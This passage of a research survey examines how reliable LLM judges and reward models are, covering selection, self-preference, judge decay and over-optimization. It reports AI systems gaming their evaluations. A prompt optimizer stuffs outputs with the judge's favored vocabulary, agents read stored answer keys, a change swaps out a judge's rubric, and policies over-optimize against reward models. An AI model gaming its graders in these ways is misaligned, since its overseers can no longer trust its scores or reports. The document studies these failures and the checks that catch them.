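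|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Judge's top score, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Judge's top score, latest if tied | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| Judge's top score, random if tied | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Winner of pairwise comparisons | −0.0191 | +0.0060 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Best by TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

Picking the version with the top judge score beat random choice on both datasets only when ties went to the earliest version. That tie-breaking rule helps on FinTabNet even if the scores carry no information, because quality tended to fall with each revision and 90% of the tables had a tie for first place. With ties broken at random, picking the top score achieved about 2% of the gain over random choice that always picking the best version would have given on FinTabNet, and 13% on OmniDocBench.

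Kim also simulated a more cautious rule, which accepts a revision only if it scores at least 20 points above the current version. This rule also beat random choice on both datasets. On FinTabNet, however, it did so by changing only 12 of the 476 tables and was no better than keeping the first version. On OmniDocBench it gained 0.0116, almost half the possible gain, but Kim picked the 20-point margin after seeing the results.

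Coarse scoring was part of the problem. Among FinTabNet pairs that differed by at least 0.05 in TEDS, the judge gave both versions the same score 42% of the time. But finer scores didn't help. GPT-5.4 tied much less often, but when it preferred one version, it chose the one with the higher TEDS only 46% of the time. The pairwise judge was right in 48% to 49% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The original judge was also inconsistent. When Kim had it score the same outputs three times, all three scores matched for only 69% of them.

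When Kim replaced the judge's feedback on 99 FinTabNet tables with a generic request to improve the output, the average loss was the same, so this is not a case of a policy learning to fool its judge. On 40 tables with eight independent drafts each, the judge again did no better than random choice. The judge was therefore already poor at ranking versions of one table before it gave any feedback, and the study is better evidence that agreement was missing from the start than that optimization reduced it.

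Some of the disagreement may not come from judge errors. Kim reviewed 48 of the errors the judge had reported and found that 34 contradicted the reference, but 28 of the 34 were differences in convention. For example, the judge called for a section label to span the whole table, while the reference put it in an ordinary cell. People reading the table might agree with the judge, but Kim had no human ratings to check this.

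### Ranking systems and ranking candidates

A judge that often picks the worse of two outputs can still be good at ranking the systems that produced them. Suppose system A's answer is better than system B's on every input, and the judge picks A's answer 60% of the time. Over 100 inputs, there is about a 97% chance that most of its picks favor A. But if the same judge is used to choose one answer per input, it keeps the worse one 40% of the time, no matter how many inputs there are.

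*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how well judges match individual human votes and how well they rank systems, using 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with a kappa of 0.30, but it put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently from the humans. Averaging over many inputs cancels a judge's errors only if they don't consistently favor particular systems.

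For choosing among candidates, the average can mislead in another way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the results with reference scores supplied with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores. The overall correlation combines the two levels:

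r = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, so telling apart answers to the same prompt contributes only that much of the 0.47. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time and captured 21% of the possible gain over random choice.

Stronger judges selected better outputs. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B captured 19%. For all five judges in this comparison, the within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation, so the overall correlation, the usual measure, overstated how well they could select outputs.

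Asking the judge to compare answers directly, instead of scoring each one separately, helped in one setting but not in another. With two answers per prompt, it raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, mainly by removing ties. In a stricter test with four answers, where the judge compared every pair, it did worse than separate scores. Given these results and Kim's, pairwise judging is worth testing on the task at hand but can't be assumed to help.

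### An optimizer that copied the judge's vocabulary

A prompt optimizer can turn a judge's preference into an instruction that affects every later output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such optimizers for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a violation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation included boilerplate full of the terms this judge favored. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding violations did not change.

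This is the clearest case here of a judge's score diverging from the work it is meant to measure, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same kind of judge had also rejected correct explanations for lacking a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have been deserved. Precision in finding violations doesn't measure how good the explanations were. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases in that range can produce both percentages, so the set of graded explanations must have changed between the two measurements.

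In controlled tests with deliberately flawed rewards, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* found that rewriting prompts generally increased reward hacking and lowered the true reward, though the optimizer was told to look for loopholes. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that even giving the same uninformative output to every prompt could score highly on an automatic benchmark.

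Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt. This judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them, and a model tuned to match the engineers had labeled the other 39.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | score limits for backend memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
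| 4 | step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | score limits for interface leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output helps and that better instructions don't. The evidence for this is weak, because the last round beat the first by only three repositories. The drop in agreement outside the tuning set is more instructive. A prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched the human scores for 80% of them, but matched only 51.9% of the scores in the full set of 54. This implies about 41% agreement on the other 39, although part of the drop may come from the switch from human to model labels.

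### What the fixed checks caught

Wahi responded by checking every prompt change against fixed rules. Before a change takes effect, the system limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces the required output format. An LLM reviewer must also approve the change, but it can't override a rejection by the rules. The system then reruns the test cases and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate. Some suites also include a case with a deliberately wrong reference answer, so an agent that passes it has probably seen the answer key. In one early suite, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, and one of those agents scored 68.1% once it no longer had access to them.

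Over roughly 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved changes that lowered the pass rate after the LLM reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another involved a change that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's own ratings had been. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the rubric change.

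The vocabulary trick is not among the 13. The rule for keeping a change requires only that the pass rate not fall, and the trick raised it. Held-out cases might not expose the trick either. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper that draws on the same system, that new inputs scored by the same judge can reveal memorized cases but miss a shortcut that works on all inputs. The fixed checks protect well against broken prompts and leaked answers, but someone still has to grade the explanations by other means.

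The report shows that these failures can happen in a working system. It can't show how often they happen, because Wahi recorded them while pursuing other goals, used models from one family, and mostly ran each test once. Wahi also didn't run the system without the checks for comparison, so the 13 interventions don't measure how much the checks improved the final prompts.

### Best-of-four with human graders

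A more encouraging result comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing reports, slides and spreadsheets. Experts compared GPT-5's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. OpenAI then made several changes at once. It used a longer prompt that told the model to check its files for errors and inspect them as images, let the model fetch web content, and had a GPT-5 grader choose the best of four submissions. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

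Patwardhan and colleagues credit the gain to prompting, and some evidence supports this. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its files as images rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared. But the grader, which chose among four submissions, could also have favored the cleaner files. The 5-point gain could equally be 3 points from the prompt and 2 from selection, or 7 from the prompt and a loss of 2 from selection. To separate the two effects, experts would have to compare the grader's choice with a random pick from the same four submissions.

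The result shows that people preferred the output of the whole procedure, which neither Kim nor Wahi could establish for their procedures, but not how often the GPT-5 grader chose what an expert would have chosen.

### Candidates, similarity and feedback

If 2% of outputs have a given error, selecting the best of four candidates by judge score can raise that share to at most 8%. Whether even this much selection is safe depends on which outputs the judge scores wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible outputs, whose average true quality is 0.31. If the judge overrates the two rarest outputs, best-of-four still raises average quality to 0.62. If it instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, best-of-four lowers average quality to 0.05.

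Selection pressure can be weaker than the number of candidates suggests, because some candidates may be duplicates. Kim's eight versions of each table included on average only 3.3 different ones on FinTabNet and 2.7 on OmniDocBench. When candidates are this similar, a bad choice does little harm, but the judge's noise and small preferences are more likely to determine the choice. When candidates differ more, they are easier to judge. In the data from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, with no change to the judge.

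The same pattern appeared when Kim repeated the revision loop with other generators on 100 tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the weakest first versions and gained 0.092 in TEDS, and the judge's choices beat random ones under every tie rule. Kimi K2.6 had the best first versions and lost 0.064. A developer without reference answers can't easily tell which of these situations applies.

Feedback adds pressure because it changes what the generator produces. In Kim's loop, the output changed in 46% of revisions with the judge's comments and 16% without them, and the average loss was the same. Wahi's optimizer also keeps the LLM reviewer's objections for up to three attempts, so a change that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that reviewer better. Prompt rewriting isn't limited in the way best-of-n is, because one added instruction can put a phrase in nearly all outputs.

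## Agreement broken down by the model that wrote the output

Developers often keep using a judge while the models it grades improve. If the judge's agreement with humans is averaged over several source models, the average can hide a drop on the newest ones, which are usually the ones people most want to compare. Breaking agreement down by source model reveals such drops, but optimization is only one of several possible causes of lower agreement on a stronger model.

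### GDPval's automated grader

The experts who grade GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, needed more than an hour on average to compare a model's work with a human professional's, so Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict the experts' choices on the 220 public tasks. Let H be an expert's verdict and A the grader's, where 1 means a preference for the model's work, 0 a preference for the human's, and 0.5 a tie. Agreement is the average of

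1 − |H − A|

The experts' agreement with one another is the same average, taken over pairs of experts. Suppose three experts give a deliverable 1, 1 and 0.5, and the grader gives it 1. The grader's agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 83%. The three pairs of experts have agreements of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 67%. The formula favors ties, since a grader that called every comparison a tie would always score at least 50%.

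Across all source models, the grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, and agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. These figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader often could not handle, such as those that required internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI says in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that the grader is less reliable than experts and that the company does not use it to replace them.

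The grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work by other companies' models. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the least capable models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's.

### Closer contests lower agreement

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Ignore ties, and suppose that two graders each prefer the model's work with probability p, independently of each other and of the task. They agree with probability

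p² + (1 − p)²

The next table applies this to the win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues report for four OpenAI models. It also shows the agreement of a grader with a constant kappa of 0.3 and of one that always picks the human's work.

| Source model | Win rate | Agreement by chance | Agreement at kappa 0.3 | Always picking the human's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 85% | 87.5% |
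| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 71% | 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 68% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 67% | 61.0% |

A grader that never opened a file would thus agree with humans 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o's outputs but only 61% on GPT-5's. Two independent experts would agree with each other only 78% of the time on GPT-4o's outputs. Raw agreement therefore can't show whether a grader has become worse at judging stronger models.

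The trend reverses once models win more than half of their comparisons. In a 2026 update, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. If all of those were wins, chance agreement would rise back to 62%, and the grader could agree with humans more often without judging any better.

The 5-point gap between the grader and the experts also matters more if chance agreement is higher. If chance agreement is 52%, the grader's agreement above chance is 73% of the experts'. If chance agreement is 60%, that share falls to 53%.

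A chance correction isn't enough, because the same win rate can arise in different ways. If GPT-5 is clearly better on 39% of tasks and clearly worse on the rest, experts will always agree with one another. If instead 39% of experts would prefer GPT-5's output on every task, two experts will agree only 52% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes several human verdicts on the same outputs, so the human ceiling has to be measured separately for each source model. Many comparisons in GDPval seem to have been close. When other experts rated GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings put the GPT-5 output ahead.

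The closeness of the contests doesn't fully explain why the grader fell further below the human ceiling on OpenAI's own models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the most even contests, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, yet it belongs to the group of non-OpenAI models, on which the grader came closest to that ceiling.

The 2025 agreement figures are also a poor guide to later versions of the benchmark. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs a variant in which LLM judges compare models' work directly. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the firm replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three frontier models in June 2026 and set the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1000. A score above 1000 therefore means that the LLM panel rated a model's work above the experts', and human experts might disagree. How often they would disagree can't be inferred from the 65.7%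 agreement figure, which was measured with a different judge and weaker source models.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement on capable OpenAI models to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. They cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models can recognize their own outputs and tend to favor them. The explanation is plausible for a grader based on GPT-5, but low agreement is weak evidence for it, because a grader that is too harsh on OpenAI's models would also disagree with the experts more often.

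Strong favoritism can even leave agreement almost unchanged. Suppose experts prefer a model's work 39% of the time, and a biased grader switches its verdict from the human's work to the model's in 10% of all comparisons, regardless of which the experts prefer. Of those switches, 61% create a disagreement and 39% remove one, so agreement falls by only 2.2 points. If experts preferred the model's work 50% of the time, agreement wouldn't fall at all. But the model's win rate according to the grader rises by 10 points in either case. Self-preference is therefore much easier to see by comparing the grader's win rate for the model with the experts' than by looking at agreement.

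Let b(j, m) be the average score that judge j gives to model m, minus the average score that humans give to the same outputs. A positive value means that the judge overrates the model. To estimate judge j's preference for its own model, one can compare it with an unrelated judge k:

self-preference = [b(j, own) − b(j, others)] − [b(k, own) − b(k, others)]

In both brackets, "own" means judge j's model. The second bracket is necessary because every judge may overrate a model's outputs, for instance because the model writes confidently. If judge j overrates its own model by 8 points and other models by 2, while judge k overrates the same two groups by 5 and 2, the estimate is (8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3 points, whereas it would be 6 without the second bracket.

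Preference leakage is a related bias in which a judge favors models trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model. For example, a small model trained on GPT-5's answers may pick up habits that a GPT-5 judge rewards, even if another company released the small model. This bias is harder to detect because developers rarely disclose where their training data came from, and a judge that seems unrelated may have learned from the same texts. A clean test would train copies of one base model on answers from different model families, then have human raters and judges from each family grade the outputs of all the copies. GDPval compares finished commercial models, so it can't separate preference leakage from self-preference or from other differences between companies.

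The human verdicts may also contain some favoritism. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but experts could sometimes have guessed the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. An expert's opinion of a company could then lower the grader's agreement with humans on that company's models, even if the grader were unbiased.

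*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of advanced software engineering, uses a grader from the developer of two of the models it ranks, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both placed below three Claude models, so self-preference can't explain which models ranked highest, though it could have affected the order further down.

The same benchmark shows that a grader may agree well with humans on single criteria but less well on whole outputs. On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the first engineer's labeling to provide a human ceiling for agreement. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each matched the first engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, and the second engineer did so on 85%. When choosing between two whole attempts at a task, Gemini 4 Argon matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13, and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the graders with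 confidence, because the 95% interval for 9 out of 15 runs from 32% to 84%. The engineers had also seen the graders' verdicts on criteria where the graders were unanimous, which may have raised all the single-criterion figures.

### A judge that stayed stable across four models

Agreement doesn't always vary with the source model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rare facts about which reliable sources disagree. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. A complete answer must include both. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, received the verified answers and rated each response as complete, partial or failed. Three graduate students rated responses from four frontier models in the same way.

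| Source model | Complete answers, by humans | Complete answers, by judge | Difference (points) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | +1.4 | 92.8% | 0.866 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 92.6% | 0.859 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | +1.5 | 90.1% | 0.815 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | +0.9 | 93.4% | 0.877 |

Agreement varied by about three points across the four models, and the judge ranked them exactly as the humans did. Its agreement with humans on its own outputs was close to the average. It overrated every model slightly and overrated its own outputs the most, but only by about 0.8 points more than the average for the other three models. There was no second judge, so even this small difference could come from how GPT-5.6-Sol writes its answers.

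Chance agreement, calculated from each agreement figure and its kappa, is between 46% and 48% for all four models, so differences in it can't distort this comparison much. The similar values also mean that the test covers a narrow range of abilities. Pan and colleagues used the judge on 32 models, the weakest of which gave complete answers to only 1.4% of questions, but the human check covered only these four strong ones. They also don't report how often the students agreed with one another, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 7% to 10% disagreement comes from errors by the judge.

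The task probably explains much of the stability. Because the judge had the verified answers, it only needed to check whether a response of at most three sentences contained them. This check isn't much harder when a stronger model wrote the response. In GDPval, the grader had to compare two long pieces of professional work, and the differences are subtler when the work is better.

*SteuerLLM* (2026) reports similar stability for a judge of answers about German tax law. Over 59 evaluations, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the judge's scores and the average human scores was 0.718, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.82. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.718 means that the judge and humans put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 86% of the time. The correlation was also high for each source model separately, which *SteuerLLM* treats as evidence that the judge favors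 no particular kind of model. But high correlations within each model's answers can't show this, because they would stay the same if the judge added 10 points to every answer from one model. Each model's correlation is also based on only a few of the 59 evaluations.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

A study of whether stronger outputs are inherently harder to judge has to rule out favoritism and differences in win rates. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by using problems with known answers. Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, contains 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Each source model answered every problem 20 times. The researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model and asked a judge to pick the better one.

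Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a preference for that model can't change the verdict. Each judge also saw only responses from other model families. Every pair has exactly one correct response, and a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks that response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% for every source model.

The source models fell into two separate groups. The weak ones, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt, while the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. The weak and strong test sets used the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the results.

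Singh and colleagues trained three judges on responses from one group or the other, with 70,000 examples each. GPT-4o wrote sample judgments with explanations, which the researchers sorted by whether the verdict was correct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate the correct judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of judgments and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. A third method combines the two. The table gives each judge's accuracy, in percent, on problems outside its training data.

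| Judge | Training method | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
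| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral 8B | both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Singh and colleagues measure how "future-proof" a judge is by training it on weak responses and subtracting its accuracy on weak responses from its accuracy on strong ones. The result was negative in all nine cases, with drops of 0.9 to 6.2 points. The "refresh advantage" is the gain on strong responses from training on strong responses instead of weak ones. It was positive in all nine cases, from 0.3 points to 7.6. The largest gain was for Ministral 8B with both methods. (In the text, Singh and colleagues credit it to the 24-billion-parameter judge with DPO, for which their accuracy table gives only 4.4 points.)

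The same judges also did worse on strong responses before any of this training, so outdated training data may not explain the drop. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 30.8% on weak responses to 27.8% on strong ones, Ministral 8B from 33.8% to 29.1%, and Mistral Small 24B from 40.8% to 38.0%. The average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 points for the judges trained on weak responses. Strong models' mistakes therefore seem harder to spot, perhaps because their wrong solutions look more like right ones. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.

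Up-to-date training data still helped. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones, so suitable training can more than make up for the added difficulty. These judges also remained usable on responses from older models. Compared with judges trained on weak responses, they were on average 4.1 points more accurate on strong responses and 1.1 points less accurate on weak ones, where the difference ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

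Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute than full retraining. They took the DPO judges trained on weak responses and trained them for one pass through the strong ones. Accuracy on strong responses rose from 33.9% to 37.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral Small 24B, while Ministral 8B stayed at about 55%. The researchers describe the remaining advantage of full retraining as close to zero for the two Mistral models, but their accuracy table shows all three judges still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the fully retrained ones. The fully retrained judges had made three passes through the strong responses, so more passes might have closed some of that gap.

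The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields that mostly test knowledge. Two judges trained on weak responses lost 0.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy on strong ones, and retraining raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about one point, so most of these drops could be due to chance. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but they are not independent because the judges shared test data.

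New questions could affect a judge's accuracy more than new source models do. After Mistral Small 24B was trained with both methods on strong responses, it correctly judged 81.3% of new response pairs for problems in its training data, but only 71.1% for problems it hadn't trained on. Before training, its accuracy was about the same on both sets of problems. A developer who tests a judge on a new model and new questions at the same time could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

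This study measures the judge against correctness, so the results can't show how agreement with humans would change. A wrong solution that misleads the judge might also mislead a human rater, so agreement with humans could stay high while accuracy fell. The models that wrote the solutions are also far weaker than current ones, and even the strong group failed at least half of the problems per attempt.

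### Weaker judges and optimized models

A judge may also do worse on a new model because that model is more capable than the judge. If so, a stronger judge should lose less accuracy on strong responses. The shelf-life results give little support for this. Mistral Small 24B was more accurate than the two smaller judges on both old and new outputs with every training method. But of the nine drops in accuracy from old to new outputs, it had both the smallest (0.9 points, with SFT) and the largest (6.2 points, with both methods). The study had only one larger judge, so this is weak evidence either way.

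In GDPval, self-preference fits the differences in agreement by company better than the grader being too weak to judge the models' work. Weakness is an unlikely explanation because Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-5 in the experts' comparisons. If relative ability were the main problem, the GPT-5-based grader should have had more trouble with Claude's work than with work by OpenAI's older models. Comparing the grader's win rates with the experts' would test for self-preference directly.

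Optimization is the hardest cause to identify from a comparison of source models, because a newer model usually also differs from an older one in size, data and other training methods. Company disclosures about training for a benchmark can be incomplete. OpenAI reports that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and that performance improved, but does not say what provided the training signal. The automated grader's agreement with experts on that version's work could be much lower than 65.7% if the grader itself provided the signal, though there is less reason to expect a drop if human experts did.

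The stable results don't isolate the effect of optimization either. GPT-5.6-Sol's agreement with humans was similar across four models, but there is no sign that anyone had trained those models to satisfy this judge on these questions. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to optimize one model against a known judge and have the same kind of human raters label its outputs before and after.

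## New human labels on optimized outputs

OpenAI had run much of this experiment by 2020, using a learned reward model instead of a prompted judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained reward models on these choices, then trained policies to score highly on the reward models. Labelers compared summaries from before and after the policy training.

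### Summaries before and after training

Researchers trained a series of policies against an early version of a reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, to find out how far they could optimize against it. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written summaries that came with the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preference fell increasingly below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The 2022 gold-model experiments reproduced this pattern without human labels.

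The paper shows the separation as a curve and doesn't give a single KL value where it begins. The finished policies had a KL of 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, while the published examples of over-optimized summaries come from a policy at 250 nats. Those summaries are long and strange but still give the rough gist of the post.

For the finished 6.7-billion-parameter policy, Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the reward model agreed with people on summaries from before and after training against it. Each comparison is between two summaries that the same model wrote of one post, so guessing would score 50%. The figures after ± are standard errors.

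| Compared with a labeler's choice | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 | −10.4 |
| Reward model used in training (6.7B) | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Smaller reward model (1.3B) | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | −10.1 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | −7.0 |

The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by about three standard errors, so the drop is probably real. But labelers also seem to have agreed less with one another on the trained policy's summaries, probably because those summaries were harder to tell apart, and the reward model's agreement with labelers stayed close to their agreement with one another. The smaller reward model lost at least as much agreement even though it did not provide this policy's reward. That fits the explanation, but the smaller model learned from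 the same labels and may share some of the larger model's errors. Labelers' agreement with one another after the policy was trained is also uncertain enough that the reward model's agreement with them could differ from it by several points.

Comparing the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones can reveal a flaw that training has put into every summary the policy writes. Pairs from a single model would hide such a flaw because both summaries would have it. People preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. The correction is needed because the reward model gave more credit for length than people did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher 66% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

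Unlike an off-the-shelf judge, the finished reward models were trained partly on more than 8,600 human comparisons of summaries written by policies already optimized against the previous reward model. This may be why agreement held up as well as it did, but Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy without those labels for comparison.

### Research plans and expert preferences

The main evidence that human-rated gains can survive training against an LLM judge comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a research goal and a ten-item rubric that language models extracted from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans with access to the rubric. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general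 guidelines, which include having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort, and counted the item as satisfied only if it found no violation. Plans longer than 750 words incurred a penalty.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 new goals from a model before and after training. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points). Its plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 before training.

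The improvement was uneven across criteria. Experts preferred the trained model 77.1% of the time for meeting the requirements, 73.4% for likely research outcomes and 72.5% for soundness. But they preferred it only 43.7% of the time for clarity about what to do and 36.4% for feasibility. They judged feasibility by whether a plan avoided unnecessary steps and complexity.

Grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had already pointed to the feasibility problem during training. Claude used the same rubrics and guidelines as the training grader, but its grades did not contribute to the reward. Its scores for cost and effort efficiency fell, while the training grader's rose. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge around step 120. The training grader's scores for whether plans were specific enough kept rising after about step 140, but Claude's did not. Goel and colleagues found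 that the later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores.

They therefore chose the checkpoint from step 100, the only trained version the experts saw. The 70% preference is good evidence that people value what a policy learns from moderate optimization, when a stronger judge is used to help choose the stopping point. We don't know what the experts would have thought of a plan from the end of training.

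The experts' votes were also noisy. All three agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 of them. Assuming no ties, two experts agreed about 55% of the time, slightly below the 58% expected by chance at a 70% preference rate. The average over 300 comparisons can still be reliable, but one expert's vote is a poor standard for testing a judge on a single pair. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus, so the votes contained some signal that models could predict. We can't tell from that kappa whether optimization reduced agreement, because the jury did not provide the reward and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

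This result looks better than the one from Scale AI, where a panel of models preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it judged without the rubric. Several differences could explain this, but no experiment distinguishes between them. The length cap kept plans from growing longer, as the medical answers did when they gained false claims. The guidelines penalized faults in every part of a plan, whereas the medical rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, removing the guidelines lowered the share of rubric items that Claude credited from 29.7% to 19.8%, though Claude graded with the guidelines, which favors the policy trained with them. People and models may also value different things.

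### Two small checks of measuring judges

Two 2026 studies had people check a judge on outputs from optimized models, but it was the judge that measured the results, not the one that provided the reward.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. Llama-3.1-8B played the user and provided the reward by predicting how satisfied that user would be. Half the users were easy to exploit, for example because they wanted encouragement to start smoking. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no part in the reward, measured how far responses encouraged harmful behavior or echoed the user's politics.

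The three researchers rated 150 of the responses without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. They made responses from the last third of training three times as likely to be sampled, so these probably made up a little over half of the sample. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle numerical ratings and falls when one rater scores higher overall than another. Alpha was 0.786 between the judge and the average of two researchers, and 0.807 between a researcher and the average of the other two.

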